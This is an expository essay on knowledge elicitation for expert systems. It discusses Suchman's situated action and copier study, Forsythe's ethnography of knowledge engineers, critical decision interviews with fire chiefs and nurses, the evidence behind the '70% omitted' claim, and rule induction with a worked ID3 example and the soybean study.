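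*Diagnostic reasoning in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2022 review in the *BMJ*, still describes diagnosis as generating hypotheses and then testing them. It adds that experts generate hypotheses quickly and intuitively, by remembering particular examples of each disease. Norman also co-authored this review, so it is not an independent assessment of his earlier work.

If the review is right, thinking aloud will reveal more about how doctors test a hypothesis than about where it came from. A cardiologist may say "endocarditis" after the third finding because the case resembles those of patients he has seen, even if he doesn't consciously recall any of them. The protocol will contain the name of the disease and perhaps his reasons for keeping it, but a program will need some substitute for his experience with those patients if it is to suggest the disease at the same point.

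## Did knowledge engineers mistake accounts of work for the work itself?

To some extent knowledge engineers did, because they relied heavily on interviews and often saw little of the work. Earlier critics had doubted that experts know their own minds. In the 1980s, the anthropologists Lucy Suchman and Diana Forsythe argued that even an expert who reports his thoughts accurately can leave out much of what makes the work succeed, because it was never in his thoughts.

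Suppose the valve operator says, "Pump's rough. Shut the feed," and that is exactly what he thought. He can hear the pump because his desk is against the pump-room wall. He can safely shut the feed early because a colleague upstream always keeps space free for the liquid. He had no reason to think about the desk or the colleague, so even a perfect think-aloud protocol would include neither. But a program with the rule "if the pump is rough, shut the feed" might cause a spill at a plant where nobody keeps that space free.

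### Plans as resources

In her doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) opposed the idea that people act by carrying out plans in their heads. She called her alternative "situated action", meaning that what people do depends in essential ways on their circumstances. Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Xerox issued the thesis, which grew into a 1987 book of the same title. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science.

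Suchman began by comparing two navigators. A European charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course. A knowledge engineer would find the European much easier to interview, because his chart looks like an explanation. She argued that the European also has to deal with conditions as they arise, so his chart doesn't describe how he actually sails.

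On her account, people use plans before acting to think about what to do, and afterwards to explain what they did. A plan made beforehand has to be vague because nobody can foresee all the circumstances. An explanation given afterwards tends to leave out the improvising and make the action look as if it followed the plan. In the 1987 book she compared a plan to a map, which doesn't control the traveller's movements.

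Another of her examples is a shopping list. It specifies what the shopper should end up with, but not how to find the beans or choose between brands. An expert's stated procedure may be similar. It is adequate for a colleague, who knows how to do the rest, but a program has only the stated steps to follow.

The engineer could ask the expert to fill in what he left out, but Suchman doubted that the expert could ever finish. She cited an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who told students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers understood each other to mean. He kept asking for more precision, but each clarification added something else that needed explaining, and the students eventually complained that the task was impossible. Suchman concluded that they had been producing new descriptions rather than writing down knowledge the speakers already had in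 mind.

We have good reason to distrust an expert's list of his assumptions as a record of his thinking. If a knowledge engineer asked, a plant operator would agree that he had assumed the gauge was connected to the right tank, though the thought had probably never occurred to him. But the engineer only needs the assumptions that sometimes turn out to be false in that plant, and there may not be many of those.

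### Three pages and four copies

Suchman tested these ideas on a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system". The user answered questions about the document and the copies she wanted, and the program used her answers to choose a plan and display its instructions a few at a time. Sensors detected some of her actions, such as closing a cover, and the program moved to the next instructions when they registered the expected change. The designers assumed that a user who produced this change had understood the instructions and was following the plan.

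Suchman had earlier spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of the same copier without the help system. She could see that they were confused but was equally confused about why, so she decided she needed video. For the main study, she filmed people using the help system for the first time, some of them in pairs. She then set out each session in columns, separating what the users said and did from the small part of it that the copier's sensors detected.

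In one session, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. Older copiers took one page at a time, but this one needed all the pages together.

| What the users did | What the sensors registered | What the program did next |
|---|---|---|
| Put only the first page in the document handler | A document in the handler | Displayed the instruction to press Start |
| Pressed Start | Start selected | Made four copies and displayed a message that the copies were made |
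| Asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display | Nothing | Left the same message on the display |
| Took out page one and put in page two | The handler emptied, then filled | Displayed the instruction to remove the original |

The users were now waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program had reached the step where they had to clear the handler and finish the job. Their mistake had gone unnoticed because the sensors responded the same way to one page of a longer document as to a complete one-page document.

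In another session, the users wanted five copies of a bound document and correctly began by making a single unbound copy to feed through the machine. When only one copy appeared, they thought they had failed. The display gave the correct next instruction but didn't explain why there was only one copy, and they were stuck.

A person standing beside the copier could have sorted out both problems in seconds, because she would have seen the other two pages or heard the question. An expert who helps people with copiers does this constantly, but he might leave it out of his account of how to make copies because it isn't a step in the procedure. A knowledge engineer could correctly record every step he described and still build a program that leaves beginners stuck.

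The study can't show how often this happens, because Suchman chose jobs that had already given new users trouble and filmed only beginners. She relied on verbal reports more than her criticism of plans might suggest. She rejected interviews as data because they depend on circumstances that people recall or imagine, but she considered what users said while working her richest source of information. People working in pairs had to explain themselves to each other, which produced what she called a "naturally generated protocol". Her view on this point was quite close to Ericsson and Simon's, although they would have worried that explaining things to a partner changes a person's thinking.

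One of her medical examples shows what a protocol from one person can miss. Doctors complained that patients hid their main problem until the end of a visit. The researchers Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel traced this to the doctors, who tended to test a hypothesis as soon as a patient mentioned a symptom. After that, the patient could do little except answer questions. A doctor thinking aloud over a written case might accurately report his early hypotheses, but the protocol can't show that testing them so early stops real patients from telling him things.

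### An anthropologist among the engineers

Forsythe studied the people who built expert systems. She began her fieldwork at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory in about 1986. Over the following years she observed several American AI laboratories as a participant, attending meetings and talking to people about their work.

Forsythe (1993), in *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence*, found that knowledge engineers described their own jobs selectively. They counted thinking about problems and writing programs as work, but tended to leave out meetings, correspondence, teaching and keeping the computers running, which took up much of their time. Forsythe called these omissions "deletions" and argued that the engineers treated experts' work in the same way. They looked for knowledge that one person could state as general rules, and paid much less attention to what an expert learned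 from colleagues, the practical arrangements that made the expert's work possible, and what everyone in the workplace took for granted.

Forsythe connected these omissions with a failure that the engineers called falling off the "knowledge cliff". An expert system might do well on the cases it was built for and then give an absurd answer to a case just outside them. Douglas Lenat, who tried to give computers common sense, used the example of a medical program that is given a description of a rusty old car and diagnoses measles. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unstated assumptions about knowledge and work contributed to it.

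Her evidence for the deletions is stronger than her evidence that they caused the failures. She could compare what engineers said about their week with what she had seen them do. But a program can fail abruptly on cases outside its specialty even if its builders have captured everything an expert does within it, because they didn't specify where the specialty ends. Finding out how much the deletions matter would require building the same program twice, once from interviews alone and once with fieldwork, and testing both versions on the same unfamiliar cases.

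The engineers may also have left things out because their programs had no way to represent them. Daniel Roy makes a related criticism in an MIT course paper, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*. He argues that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers and overlooked how representing knowledge in a program always commits the builder to some view of what exists and how to reason about it. On this view, an engineer might know that the operator depends on his colleague upstream but have no way to record this in a program made of rules about gauges.

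The sociologist James Fleck, who had written about the history of AI, responded to Forsythe in "Knowing Engineers?", and she answered in "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology" (STS is science and technology studies, the field in which both were publishing). As her title indicates, the argument had moved to what anthropology is and who gets to define it. That matters for judging her method, but it doesn't show whether more fieldwork would improve an engineer's program.

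Forsythe also worked with the people she studied. She wrote *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) with Bruce Buchanan, whose group had published the standard account of building an expert system. The paper described pitfalls they had observed in how engineers conducted interviews and how they thought about the task. An engineer who thinks of interviewing as extracting ready-made rules may not notice when her own leading question has supplied a rule.

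Others in the field had similar worries. According to *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' claims about how they solve problems.

### Can symbols represent a situation?

The best-known reply to Suchman came from Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, Ericsson's co-author. In *Situated Action* (1993), they took her to be one of several writers who thought that theories based on symbols couldn't explain how people deal with the world. They defined a symbol as a pattern that can stand for something and that a system can compare with other patterns. A symbol in this sense doesn't have to be a word or something a person is conscious of.

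They pointed out that a symbolic system can act without a plan. If a sound produces the symbol for "rough pump", and that symbol immediately produces the one for "shut the valve", the system has responded directly to its circumstances. It can also recheck the situation after every step. They argued that some symbolic programs already worked in complex, changing surroundings, and that the programs built to show that symbols were unnecessary used symbols too. They therefore saw the study of how people use machines and the study of how people think as complementary.

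Suchman replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). As *The New Media Reader* points out, she had never denied that plans exist or said that AI researchers must give them up. She wanted researchers to treat plans as things people produce and use while acting, not as what controls the action.

Both sides could be right about the photocopier, because Vera and Simon's argument is about what a program can contain, whereas the knowledge engineer's problem is finding out what to put in it. A designer could easily add a rule to check whether the user has loaded the whole document. Suchman conceded in her thesis that one could imagine a test for this particular mistake, though she expected other versions of the problem to be harder to test for. So a symbolic program can represent the missing circumstance once somebody has noticed it. But the designers had already thought about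 multi-page documents and written an instruction to load all the pages, and they still needed to see people skip it.

Vera and Simon also define symbols so broadly that it is hard to think of a system that could respond intelligently without using them. This makes their conclusion harder to refute but less informative. The philosophical article *Situated cognition* accepts that they rebutted many of their opponents' claims, but argues that they overlooked an important reading of the situated view.

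Clancey had written a physician's diagnostic strategy into NEOMYCIN as rules, but by 1993 he had moved to the Institute for Research on Learning and taken the situated side. In a reply to Vera and Simon, also called *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) accused them of a category error because they treated what happens in the brain as the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read. In his later view, the representations in a program are descriptions that a human interpreter has made of the world and of behaviour, and the brain doesn't store such fixed forms or encode its representations in a language.

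On this view, NEOMYCIN's rules describe a pattern in how the physician worked, and nobody should expect to find them in his head. Hoffman had said much the same about formulas fitted to judgments. Students can still learn from such a description, so Clancey's change of mind didn't make NEOMYCIN useless. But it did undermine the idea that an engineer *extracts* rules from an expert, since in his account the two write the rules together.

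### Watching people at work

These criticisms gave engineers a reason to visit the workplace. An engineer who spends a few shifts with the operator can see where he sits, who phones him and what he writes in the log. She can ask about particular events, such as why he waited for a call before opening the valve again. She still needs him to talk, because she can learn little by only watching someone who acts a few times an hour, as Bainbridge had found with the furnace controllers.

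Some designers of elicitation methods moved in this direction. Poulymenakou, Cornford and Whitley (1990), in *Pragmatic considerations for effective knowledge acquisition*, argued that existing methods considered too narrow a range of issues in organisations, and that managers' problems called for a less obtrusive approach. Wood and Ford (1993), in *Structuring Interviews with Experts During Knowledge Elicitation*, drew on social science techniques and recommended keeping elicitation separate from programming, which should make it easier for engineers to record things they don't yet know how to represent.

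Xerox provides an example outside expert systems. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the same research centre as Suchman, followed the company's repair technicians and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company's manuals gave set procedures for finding faults, but when these failed, technicians often made sense of a machine by telling each other stories about earlier ones. Xerox later built a database called Eureka, where technicians could share tips that their colleagues had checked. Eureka left judgment to the technicians rather than to a program, and its knowledge came from many people instead of one chosen expert.

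Researchers in medical computing also took up fieldwork, but in later essays Forsythe objected to the belief that anyone with common sense can do ethnography, the anthropologist's long-term observation of a group. She thought that people without training tended to talk to a few workers and report what they said, which repeats the mistake of treating accounts of work as the work itself.

Trained observers also have to interpret what they see and hear. If Forsythe concludes that engineers assume knowledge belongs to individuals, she has inferred this from their remarks and habits, and the engineers might reasonably disagree. Suchman acknowledged that social scientists have no privileged position for describing other people's actions. She thought their main advantage was having a record that colleagues could examine, which is why she used video. But a camera pointed at the operator won't show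 the colleague upstream, so the observer who chooses where to point it is already judging where the work takes place.

An engineer can test an observer's conclusions as she would an expert's rules. If the observer thinks the operator relies on his colleague upstream, the engineer can see whether the operator kept the valve open longer on shifts when the colleague was away. If he did, her program needs to check whether there is room upstream before it shuts the feed.

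## Does asking about particular incidents give better reports?

Asking about a particular incident probably gives better reports, because the expert then has a specific event to remember. If an engineer asks a valve operator how he usually decides to shut the feed, no single memory contains the answer, so he may give a theory of how he decides. If she asks about last Tuesday's fill instead, he may recall that the level jumped while he was writing in the log, and that the pump sounded rough when he looked up.

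However, the operator can only recall what he attended to, and he can still answer a question about Tuesday with a theory instead of a memory. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did badly although they were mostly explaining particular judgments, often made only minutes earlier. The engineer learns most about the incident by asking what the operator saw, heard, expected and did. If she asks why he shut the valve, he may just repeat the 80 percent rule.

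### From failed pilots to fire chiefs

The idea of collecting incidents came from work on selecting American aircrews in the Second World War. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes an analysis of the reasons on file for dropping 1,000 trainee pilots in 1941. Many were phrases like "poor judgment" or "unsuitable temperament", which didn't help anyone choose or train later pilots. Flanagan's technique replaced such phrases with accounts of specific acts that had clearly helped or harmed the work.

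Flanagan was mainly interested in behaviour that somebody had observed. A supervisor could report that a pilot had landed with his wheels up without knowing what the pilot was thinking. The psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know the thinking as well. According to his *Critical Decision Method*, he and his colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presented it as a variant of Flanagan's technique, with added questions about the cues experts use and what they regard as typical.

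Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argued that a routine case reveals little because experts handle it automatically, while a completely new one makes them effectively novices. They looked for incidents in between, which an expert had handled well but a less experienced person might not have. They couldn't use think-aloud protocols because researchers can't schedule emergencies and experts are usually unwilling to describe their thinking during one.

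### A tanker full of jet fuel

Each interview in the fire study took about two hours. The interviewer first asked the officer to choose a recent incident that had challenged him as a commander. Klein and MacGregor preferred incidents from the previous three months, though they thought people still had good memories of vivid ones after a year or more. One chief described a tanker that had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp 18 months earlier.

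The expert tells the whole story before the detailed questions begin. In this case, the dispatcher had given the wrong location, so the chief drove towards a column of black smoke. He found the tanker on its side, split lengthwise, with a second tanker about fifty feet away. He remembered feeling relieved that the tanker wasn't split in half, which would have made an explosion more likely. While helping to move the injured driver, he asked about the load and learned that it was jet fuel.

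The interviewer and the expert then build a timeline, which can bring back more details and expose gaps in the story. The chief's conversation with the driver, for example, ended about thirty seconds after he arrived. Official records may confirm some of the times, but not that he felt relieved.

The interviewer uses the timeline to look for decision points, moments when the expert could have acted differently. The chief, for example, had refused to let his crew advance until streams of water were protecting them. Later, when a storm sewer exploded behind him, he realised that burning fuel had got into it, called for reinforcements and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers. Klein and MacGregor also count moments when a less experienced commander might have chosen differently, so the expert may have to discuss a decision he didn't know he was making.

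At each decision point, the interviewer asks about cues, goals and alternatives, and sometimes asks "what if?" Only some of the questions in Klein and MacGregor's interview guide can be answered from memory.

| Question to the chief | What he can use to answer it |
|---|---|
| What information did you have, and how did you get it? | Memory of what he saw and heard, if he attended to it |
| What other options did you consider? | Memory, if he considered any |
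| What rule were you following? | Memory if he had the rule in mind, and otherwise a theory |
| How might a less experienced officer have behaved? | His general knowledge of beginners |
| What might have happened if you had not acted? | Expectations he had at the time, or ones he works out now |

Klein and MacGregor found the last kind of question especially useful because it brought out what experts had expected. An engineer can use the answers, but she should keep them separate from the chief's memories, since when asked he could easily work out an expectation he never had on the ramp.

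The interview also reflects a theory about how experts decide. Klein and MacGregor think an experienced commander recognises a situation as typical, thinks of the usual response, and considers another only if the first won't work. They cite earlier interviews in which experts rarely reported comparing options. Those reports fit the theory, but a chief who weighed an alternative for two seconds during a fire may not remember it a year later. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that their analysis of decision points relied largely on inference.

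### The lieutenant's sixth sense

Klein's best-known case, told in *Sources of Power* (1998), is about a fire lieutenant who took his crew into a single-storey house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it kept burning. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, a decision he credited to extrasensory perception. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement he hadn't known about.

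The interviewers went over the details with the lieutenant and arrived at a better explanation. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and the fire was oddly quiet because the floor was muffling the noise. According to Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, the fire didn't match his mental model of similar fires, and he then realized from its quietness that the situation wasn't normal.

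This incident shows the value of asking about details. If the interviewers had asked the lieutenant how he knows when to leave a building, he might have told them about his sixth sense or recited the department's procedures. But by the time they spoke to him, everyone knew the fire had been in the basement. He presumably noticed during the fire that the water wasn't working, since he was spraying it. It is less clear that he noticed the quiet then, because it makes sense as a clue once one knows where the fire was. Trainees should learn that a hot, quiet fire may be burning below them, but the story can't show that this is how the lieutenant knew to leave.

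### What the nurses had noticed

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) reported the most impressive results from the method. They interviewed 17 neonatal intensive care nurses, who averaged about eight years in the specialty. Each nurse recalled incidents in which she thought her judgment had made a difference to a baby. She first described them in her own words, then answered the interviewer's probing questions.

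The probes brought out considerably more signs of illness than the nurses' unprompted accounts, which had often left the signs out or described them only in general terms. The nurses had used 70 cues in all to identify sick babies, and 25 of those (36%) appeared in none of the medical or training literature the researchers checked. Some were nearly the opposite of the signs in adults. For example, an adult with an infection may become irritable, whereas a premature baby may stop crying when someone picks it up.

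These are the exceptions that an engineer can't get from a textbook, and the researchers' company turned the findings into a training guide. But the nurses had chosen incidents in which they believed they were right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 babies have an infection, and 40 of those 50 go limp, as do 95 of the 950 who are well. The nurses will have plenty of true stories about limp babies who turned out to be infected, but only 40 of the 135 limp babies, or about 30%, have an infection. To find out how well limpness predicts infection, somebody also has to look at babies outside these stories, including those who went limp but were well.

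Even a valid cue may not be the one that alerted the nurse. She may have responded to the baby's colour, then remembered the limpness when the interviewer asked about muscle tone.

A list of cues also doesn't show how experts combine them. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports interviews with thirty experienced firefighters in Britain and Nigeria, who supplied 41 cues in total. The researchers sorted these into five types, such as safety cues and "emotive cues". The list could help someone design a training course, but a computer program would also need a rule for what to do when two of the cues conflict.

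### Can people remember what they were thinking?

In 1998 Robert Hoffman, Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt reviewed the critical decision method and were broadly satisfied with its reliability. They considered whether experts give much the same account of an incident when interviewed again, and whether separate coders find the same things in a transcript. An account can be consistent in both ways and still be false, since a chief who has told the tanker story at the station for 18 months will probably tell it much the same way twice.

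*Retention interval and eyewitness memory for events and personal identifying attributes* (1998) reports an eyewitness experiment in which people met a stranger and later tried to recall what had happened. After longer delays they recalled fewer correct facts, but the percentage of recalled facts that were wrong stayed the same. A single attempt at recall also prevented any further decline in the number of correct facts. By analogy, an expert interviewed long after an incident might give a shorter account that is no less accurate, particularly if they wrote a report at the time.

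However, that experiment tested memory for a meeting, which the researchers could check, unlike a witness's passing thoughts. People also tend to remember an event the way they have retold it, even when nobody has suggested anything false to them. Klein and MacGregor mention, apparently as a reason to expect good memory, that experts have often thought about and discussed their incidents before the interview. But those discussions could also distort their memory, because people usually tell colleagues a story to make a point and tend to leave out details that don't serve it.

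Knowing the outcome is probably a bigger problem than the delay. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates for events they believed had happened, they tended to remember them as higher than they had been. A nurse who knows that the baby had an infection may similarly remember being surer of it than she was.

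The probes can make this worse. "What did you notice about the smoke?" lets the chief say he noticed nothing in particular, but "Did the colour tell you how hot the fire was?" gives him an answer to agree with. Klein and MacGregor warn that an interviewer's guidance can bias what the expert recalls, and that people tend to think a framework covers more of a problem than it does. They also report that nearly all their experts were pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts. But the accounts often described successes the experts were proud of, and Slovic's stockbroker had been just as ready to explain a graph of his own ratings.

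### Shorter interviews

The critical decision method belongs to a family of interview and observation methods, called cognitive task analysis, for finding the judgments and cues behind skilled work. Most of these methods take a lot of time, so Laura Militello and Robert Hutton (1998) devised a shorter procedure for people who aren't researchers. The expert first divides the task into a few steps and says which ones need difficult thinking. The interviewer then works through a list of common kinds of expertise, such as noticing what others miss, and asks for an example of each. Finally, the expert goes through a realistic scenario and explains what he would do and notice at each point, and what mistakes a beginner might make.

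Militello and Hutton tested the procedure by having graduate students interview specialists in firefighting and naval electronic warfare. The students found it easy to use, and the specialists rated the material as accurate and important for training. These are sensible tests of a practical tool, but they show only that the material was good by the standards of the trade. An invented explanation can also meet those standards, so the tests don't show whether the specialists described their own reasoning accurately.

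People now use the term "cognitive task analysis" for work that involves hardly any remembered incidents. Roberts, Flin and Cleland, in *How to recognise a kick*, used Militello and Hutton's approach to analyse how offshore drillers detect signs that fluid is forcing its way into a well. They described the task using three manuals and a five-day course, then had three specialists, each with over 25 years in the industry, correct the description. They based their account of drillers' thinking partly on a model they had built earlier from interviews and observations.

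The specialists disagreed about what a driller should do when the volume of drilling fluid in the active pit changed. He could check whether the well was flowing, or first look for an ordinary cause, such as someone transferring fluid. Roberts and colleagues put the question to three more specialists to finish the analysis. Settling the question makes sense if the aim is to give trainees one clear instruction. But the disagreement may be the most interesting result for anyone who wants to know how drillers think, since some drillers may check the flow straight away while others look for an ordinary cause first.

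### Where the 70% comes from

Advocates of cognitive task analysis often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know when they explain a task. The studies behind this figure are small, and they counted different things.

Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who did this without aids omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The researchers had decided which steps were necessary by interviewing a single surgeon with cognitive task analysis and having another surgeon approve the result. Their conclusion that cognitive task analysis gave the most complete description was therefore based partly on comparing the method with itself.

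Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the windpipe. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 items, drawn up partly from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers omitted about 60% of the list: 71% of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 73% of the five decisions and 51% of the 27 actions. Because the list had only five decisions, omitting one more would raise a teacher's figure for decisions by 20 percentage points.

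A surgeon also counts as omitting a step that his colleagues mentioned and he didn't, even if he never takes that step himself. If the researchers interviewed more colleagues, the list of steps would probably get longer and each surgeon would seem to omit more.

Chao and Salvendy (1994) partly avoided this by comparing explanations with behaviour. They recorded six expert programmers at work, then used several methods to get them to explain what they had done. One programmer's explanations covered about 41% of the actions in diagnosing a fault, 53% of those in fixing it, and 29% of those in interpreting a program. He therefore left out 71% of the actions in interpreting a program, which is again close to the famous number. Combining all six programmers' explanations raised the coverage to 87%, 88% and 62%. An engineer who needs a complete procedure should therefore talk to several experts,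 although none of them may follow the whole of the combined procedure.

These studies are good evidence that an expert's first explanation can miss half the steps or more, but not that 70% of expertise is unconscious. In interviews, Sullivan's surgeons mentioned 44% of the procedure's steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. If the prompts didn't suggest the extra steps, the surgeons could have stated them from the start, and may have thought them too obvious to mention.

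Better training doesn't show whether the experts' reports were accurate either. In a trial by George Velmahos and colleagues (2004), surgical interns who took a course based on cognitive task analysis needed an average of 3.3 attempts to find a vein for a central line, compared with 6.4 for interns trained in the usual way. The trial had only 26 interns, and part of the gain may have come from simply having a proper course. But even a larger trial would only show that the instructions helped beginners, who might do well with a method that the experts don't use.

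### Asking a colleague instead

Mikael Erlandsson and Anders Jansson, Swedish researchers who studied how people control vehicles such as trains and ferries, proposed a method called collegial verbalization. They film an operator at work, then ask close colleagues who do the same job with the same equipment to watch the film and describe the thinking behind the operator's actions. The operator can work in silence, so talking doesn't change how they do the task, and the colleagues have no decision of their own to defend.

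Suppose three of the valve operator's colleagues watch a film of his fill, and each says separately that the operator was worried about how fast the level was climbing. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, they can't be remembering his thoughts. Their agreement shows that people with their training read the situation the same way, and if he is a typical operator, he may well have read it that way too. But they could all be wrong for the same reason. If the film has no sound, none of them will hear the pump or mention it, and if they all learned from the same faulty manual, they will agree on its mistakes.

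The engineer can learn more by stopping the film just before the operator acts and asking each colleague what the operator will do next. If they are usually right, they share enough of his knowledge to predict what he does, and she can try to write that knowledge into her program. If all three say he'll leave the valve open and he then shuts it, she has found a good incident to ask him about.

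## Can rules be learned from experts' decisions instead of their explanations?

Rules can often be learned from experts' decisions, provided that somebody knows what to record about each case. An operator who can't explain when he shuts the feed can still look at a fill and say "shut it" or "leave it open". A knowledge engineer can collect these decisions, along with the readings the operator had at the time, and have an algorithm search for if-then rules that reproduce them. Computer scientists call this rule induction. Policy capturing uses the same kind of data but fits a weighted sum.

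Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, was a prominent advocate of learning rules from experts' decisions. Michie (1985) pointed out in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that an expert usually trains an apprentice by presenting a carefully ordered series of examples rather than reciting rules, and the apprentice works out the rest. Michie wanted computers to learn from examples in the same way. He reported that in his laboratory's tests, the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could state.

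Interviews were also slow. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, wrote that they typically produced a few rules a day, while a complex program might need hundreds or thousands. At four rules a day, a thousand rules would take 250 working days.

### How ID3 chooses a question

Ross Quinlan was visiting Stanford in 1978 when Michie set a class there a hard chess problem. Quinlan solved it with a program that he developed into ID3. ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions about a case. The answer to each question determines the next one, until the tree reaches a decision. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule.

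Suppose the engineer has records of eight fills.

| Fill | Level climbing | Pump | Operator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Rough | Shut |
| 2 | Fast | Rough | Shut |
| 3 | Slow | Rough | Shut |
| 4 | Fast | Smooth | Shut |
| 5 | Fast | Smooth | Leave open |
| 6 | Slow | Smooth | Leave open |
| 7 | Slow | Smooth | Leave open |
| 8 | Slow | Smooth | Leave open |

ID3 has to decide whether to ask first about the climb or the pump. It measures how mixed a group of cases is by its entropy. For a group with *p* positive cases (here, "shut") and *n* negative ones, this is

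*I*(*p*, *n*) = −[*p*/(*p* + *n*)] log₂[*p*/(*p* + *n*)] − [*n*/(*p* + *n*)] log₂[*n*/(*p* + *n*)]

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 if all the decisions are the same and 1 if they are evenly divided, so the eight fills start at *I*(4, 4) = 1. A question *X* divides them into smaller groups, and ID3 averages the entropy of those groups, weighted by size:

*E*(*X*) = Σ [(*p*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ)/(*p* + *n*)] × *I*(*p*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ)

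The information gain is the reduction in entropy:

gain(*X*) = *I*(*p*, *n*) − *E*(*X*)

Splitting the cases by climb gives a fast group with three "shut" and one "leave open", and a slow group with one "shut" and three "leave open". Each group has an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. Splitting by pump gives a rough group with all three "shut", which has an entropy of 0, and a smooth group with one "shut" and four "leave open", which has an entropy of 0.72. The weighted average is 3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45, so the gain is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits. ID3 therefore splits on the pump first.

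ID3 then repeats the procedure on the five smooth fills, but it can't finish because fills 4 and 5 have the same readings but different decisions. Quinlan calls the attributes "inadequate" when this happens. The engineer has to find out what else differed between the two fills. Suppose she checks the log and finds that the level had reached 85 percent in fill 4 but stayed below 80 in all the others. If she adds "level over 80" as a third attribute, ID3 still starts with the pump, then uses the level to separate fill 4 from the other smooth fills. The rule in the finished tree is to shut the feed if the pump is rough or the level is over 80, and otherwise to leave it open.

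So the operator's 80 percent rule was true, but it accounts for only one of the four times he shut the valve. The tree doesn't use the rate of climb, although he might well have given it as a reason. Eight cases are far too few to settle the matter.

ID3 can also choose an irrelevant attribute. If the engineer had included the date, each fill would have been in its own group, with an entropy of 0. The date would have had the highest possible gain, 1 bit, and the tree would have been useless for tomorrow's fill. To correct this, Quinlan divided the gain by the amount of information in the attribute itself. Eight different dates contain 3 bits, so the date's score falls to 0.33, below the pump's score of 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58.

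### The soybean study

The best-known evidence for rule induction comes from a study of plant disease in Illinois. Michalski and Chilausky's *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules Versus Computer Induction from Examples* (1980) compared rules that experts had stated with rules that a program had derived from diagnosed cases. The program, AQ11, used a different algorithm from ID3 and derived its rules from 290 diseased soybean plants. The researchers then tested both sets of rules on 340 other plants. The cases covered 15 diseases, and the 35 descriptors included the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

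*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, a later report by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, explains how they wrote and scored the experts' rules. Plant pathologists described how they made each diagnosis, and the researchers divided the symptoms into significant and confirmatory ones. For powdery mildew, the significant signs are that it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The confirmatory signs are low rainfall and normal or above-normal temperatures.

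The program gave each disease a score, with 80% of the weight on the significant signs and 20% on the confirmatory ones. A plant with all three significant signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory signs scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for that disease and 0.79 for downy mildew. The program put the highest-scoring disease first and listed any other within 0.2 of it, so it would have listed both.

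| Result on 340 plants | Experts' stated rules | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

People usually quote only the first row. The second shows that the experts' rules nearly always included the right disease, but in about a quarter of cases they ranked another disease above it. The ranking depended on the 80% and 20% weights, which the researchers had assumed. They tried several ways of combining the signs and used whichever worked best for each set of rules, but the results don't show how much of the gap was due to the pathologists' knowledge and how much to the arithmetic.

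The induced rules also had the advantage of 290 diagnosed plants, which an engineer would normally use to correct the experts' rules as well. Michie describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 376 test plants, in which this happened. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules got 83% right at first, compared with over 99% for the induced rules. He worked hard on his rules and raised them to 93%, closing more than half of the gap, but still adopted the machine's rules for his own reference.

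The induced rules also relied partly on experts' explanations. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) objected in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 had been given background knowledge from experts, so the study compared a method that combined induction with expert knowledge to one that used expert knowledge alone.

There may have been plain errors too. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, re-examined the study in 1991 and couldn't reproduce the published results for the experts' rules. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed her findings on to the archive that distributed the data. One of the experts' rules required below-normal rainfall for a root rot, but every case of it in her files had above-normal rainfall. The files also contained impossible plants, including 39 with a canker colour but no cankers. Her copy was probably not identical to the original,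 so this doesn't show that the published figures are wrong. But a single reversed condition, whether the expert's mistake or a typist's, could make a sound expert look ignorant.

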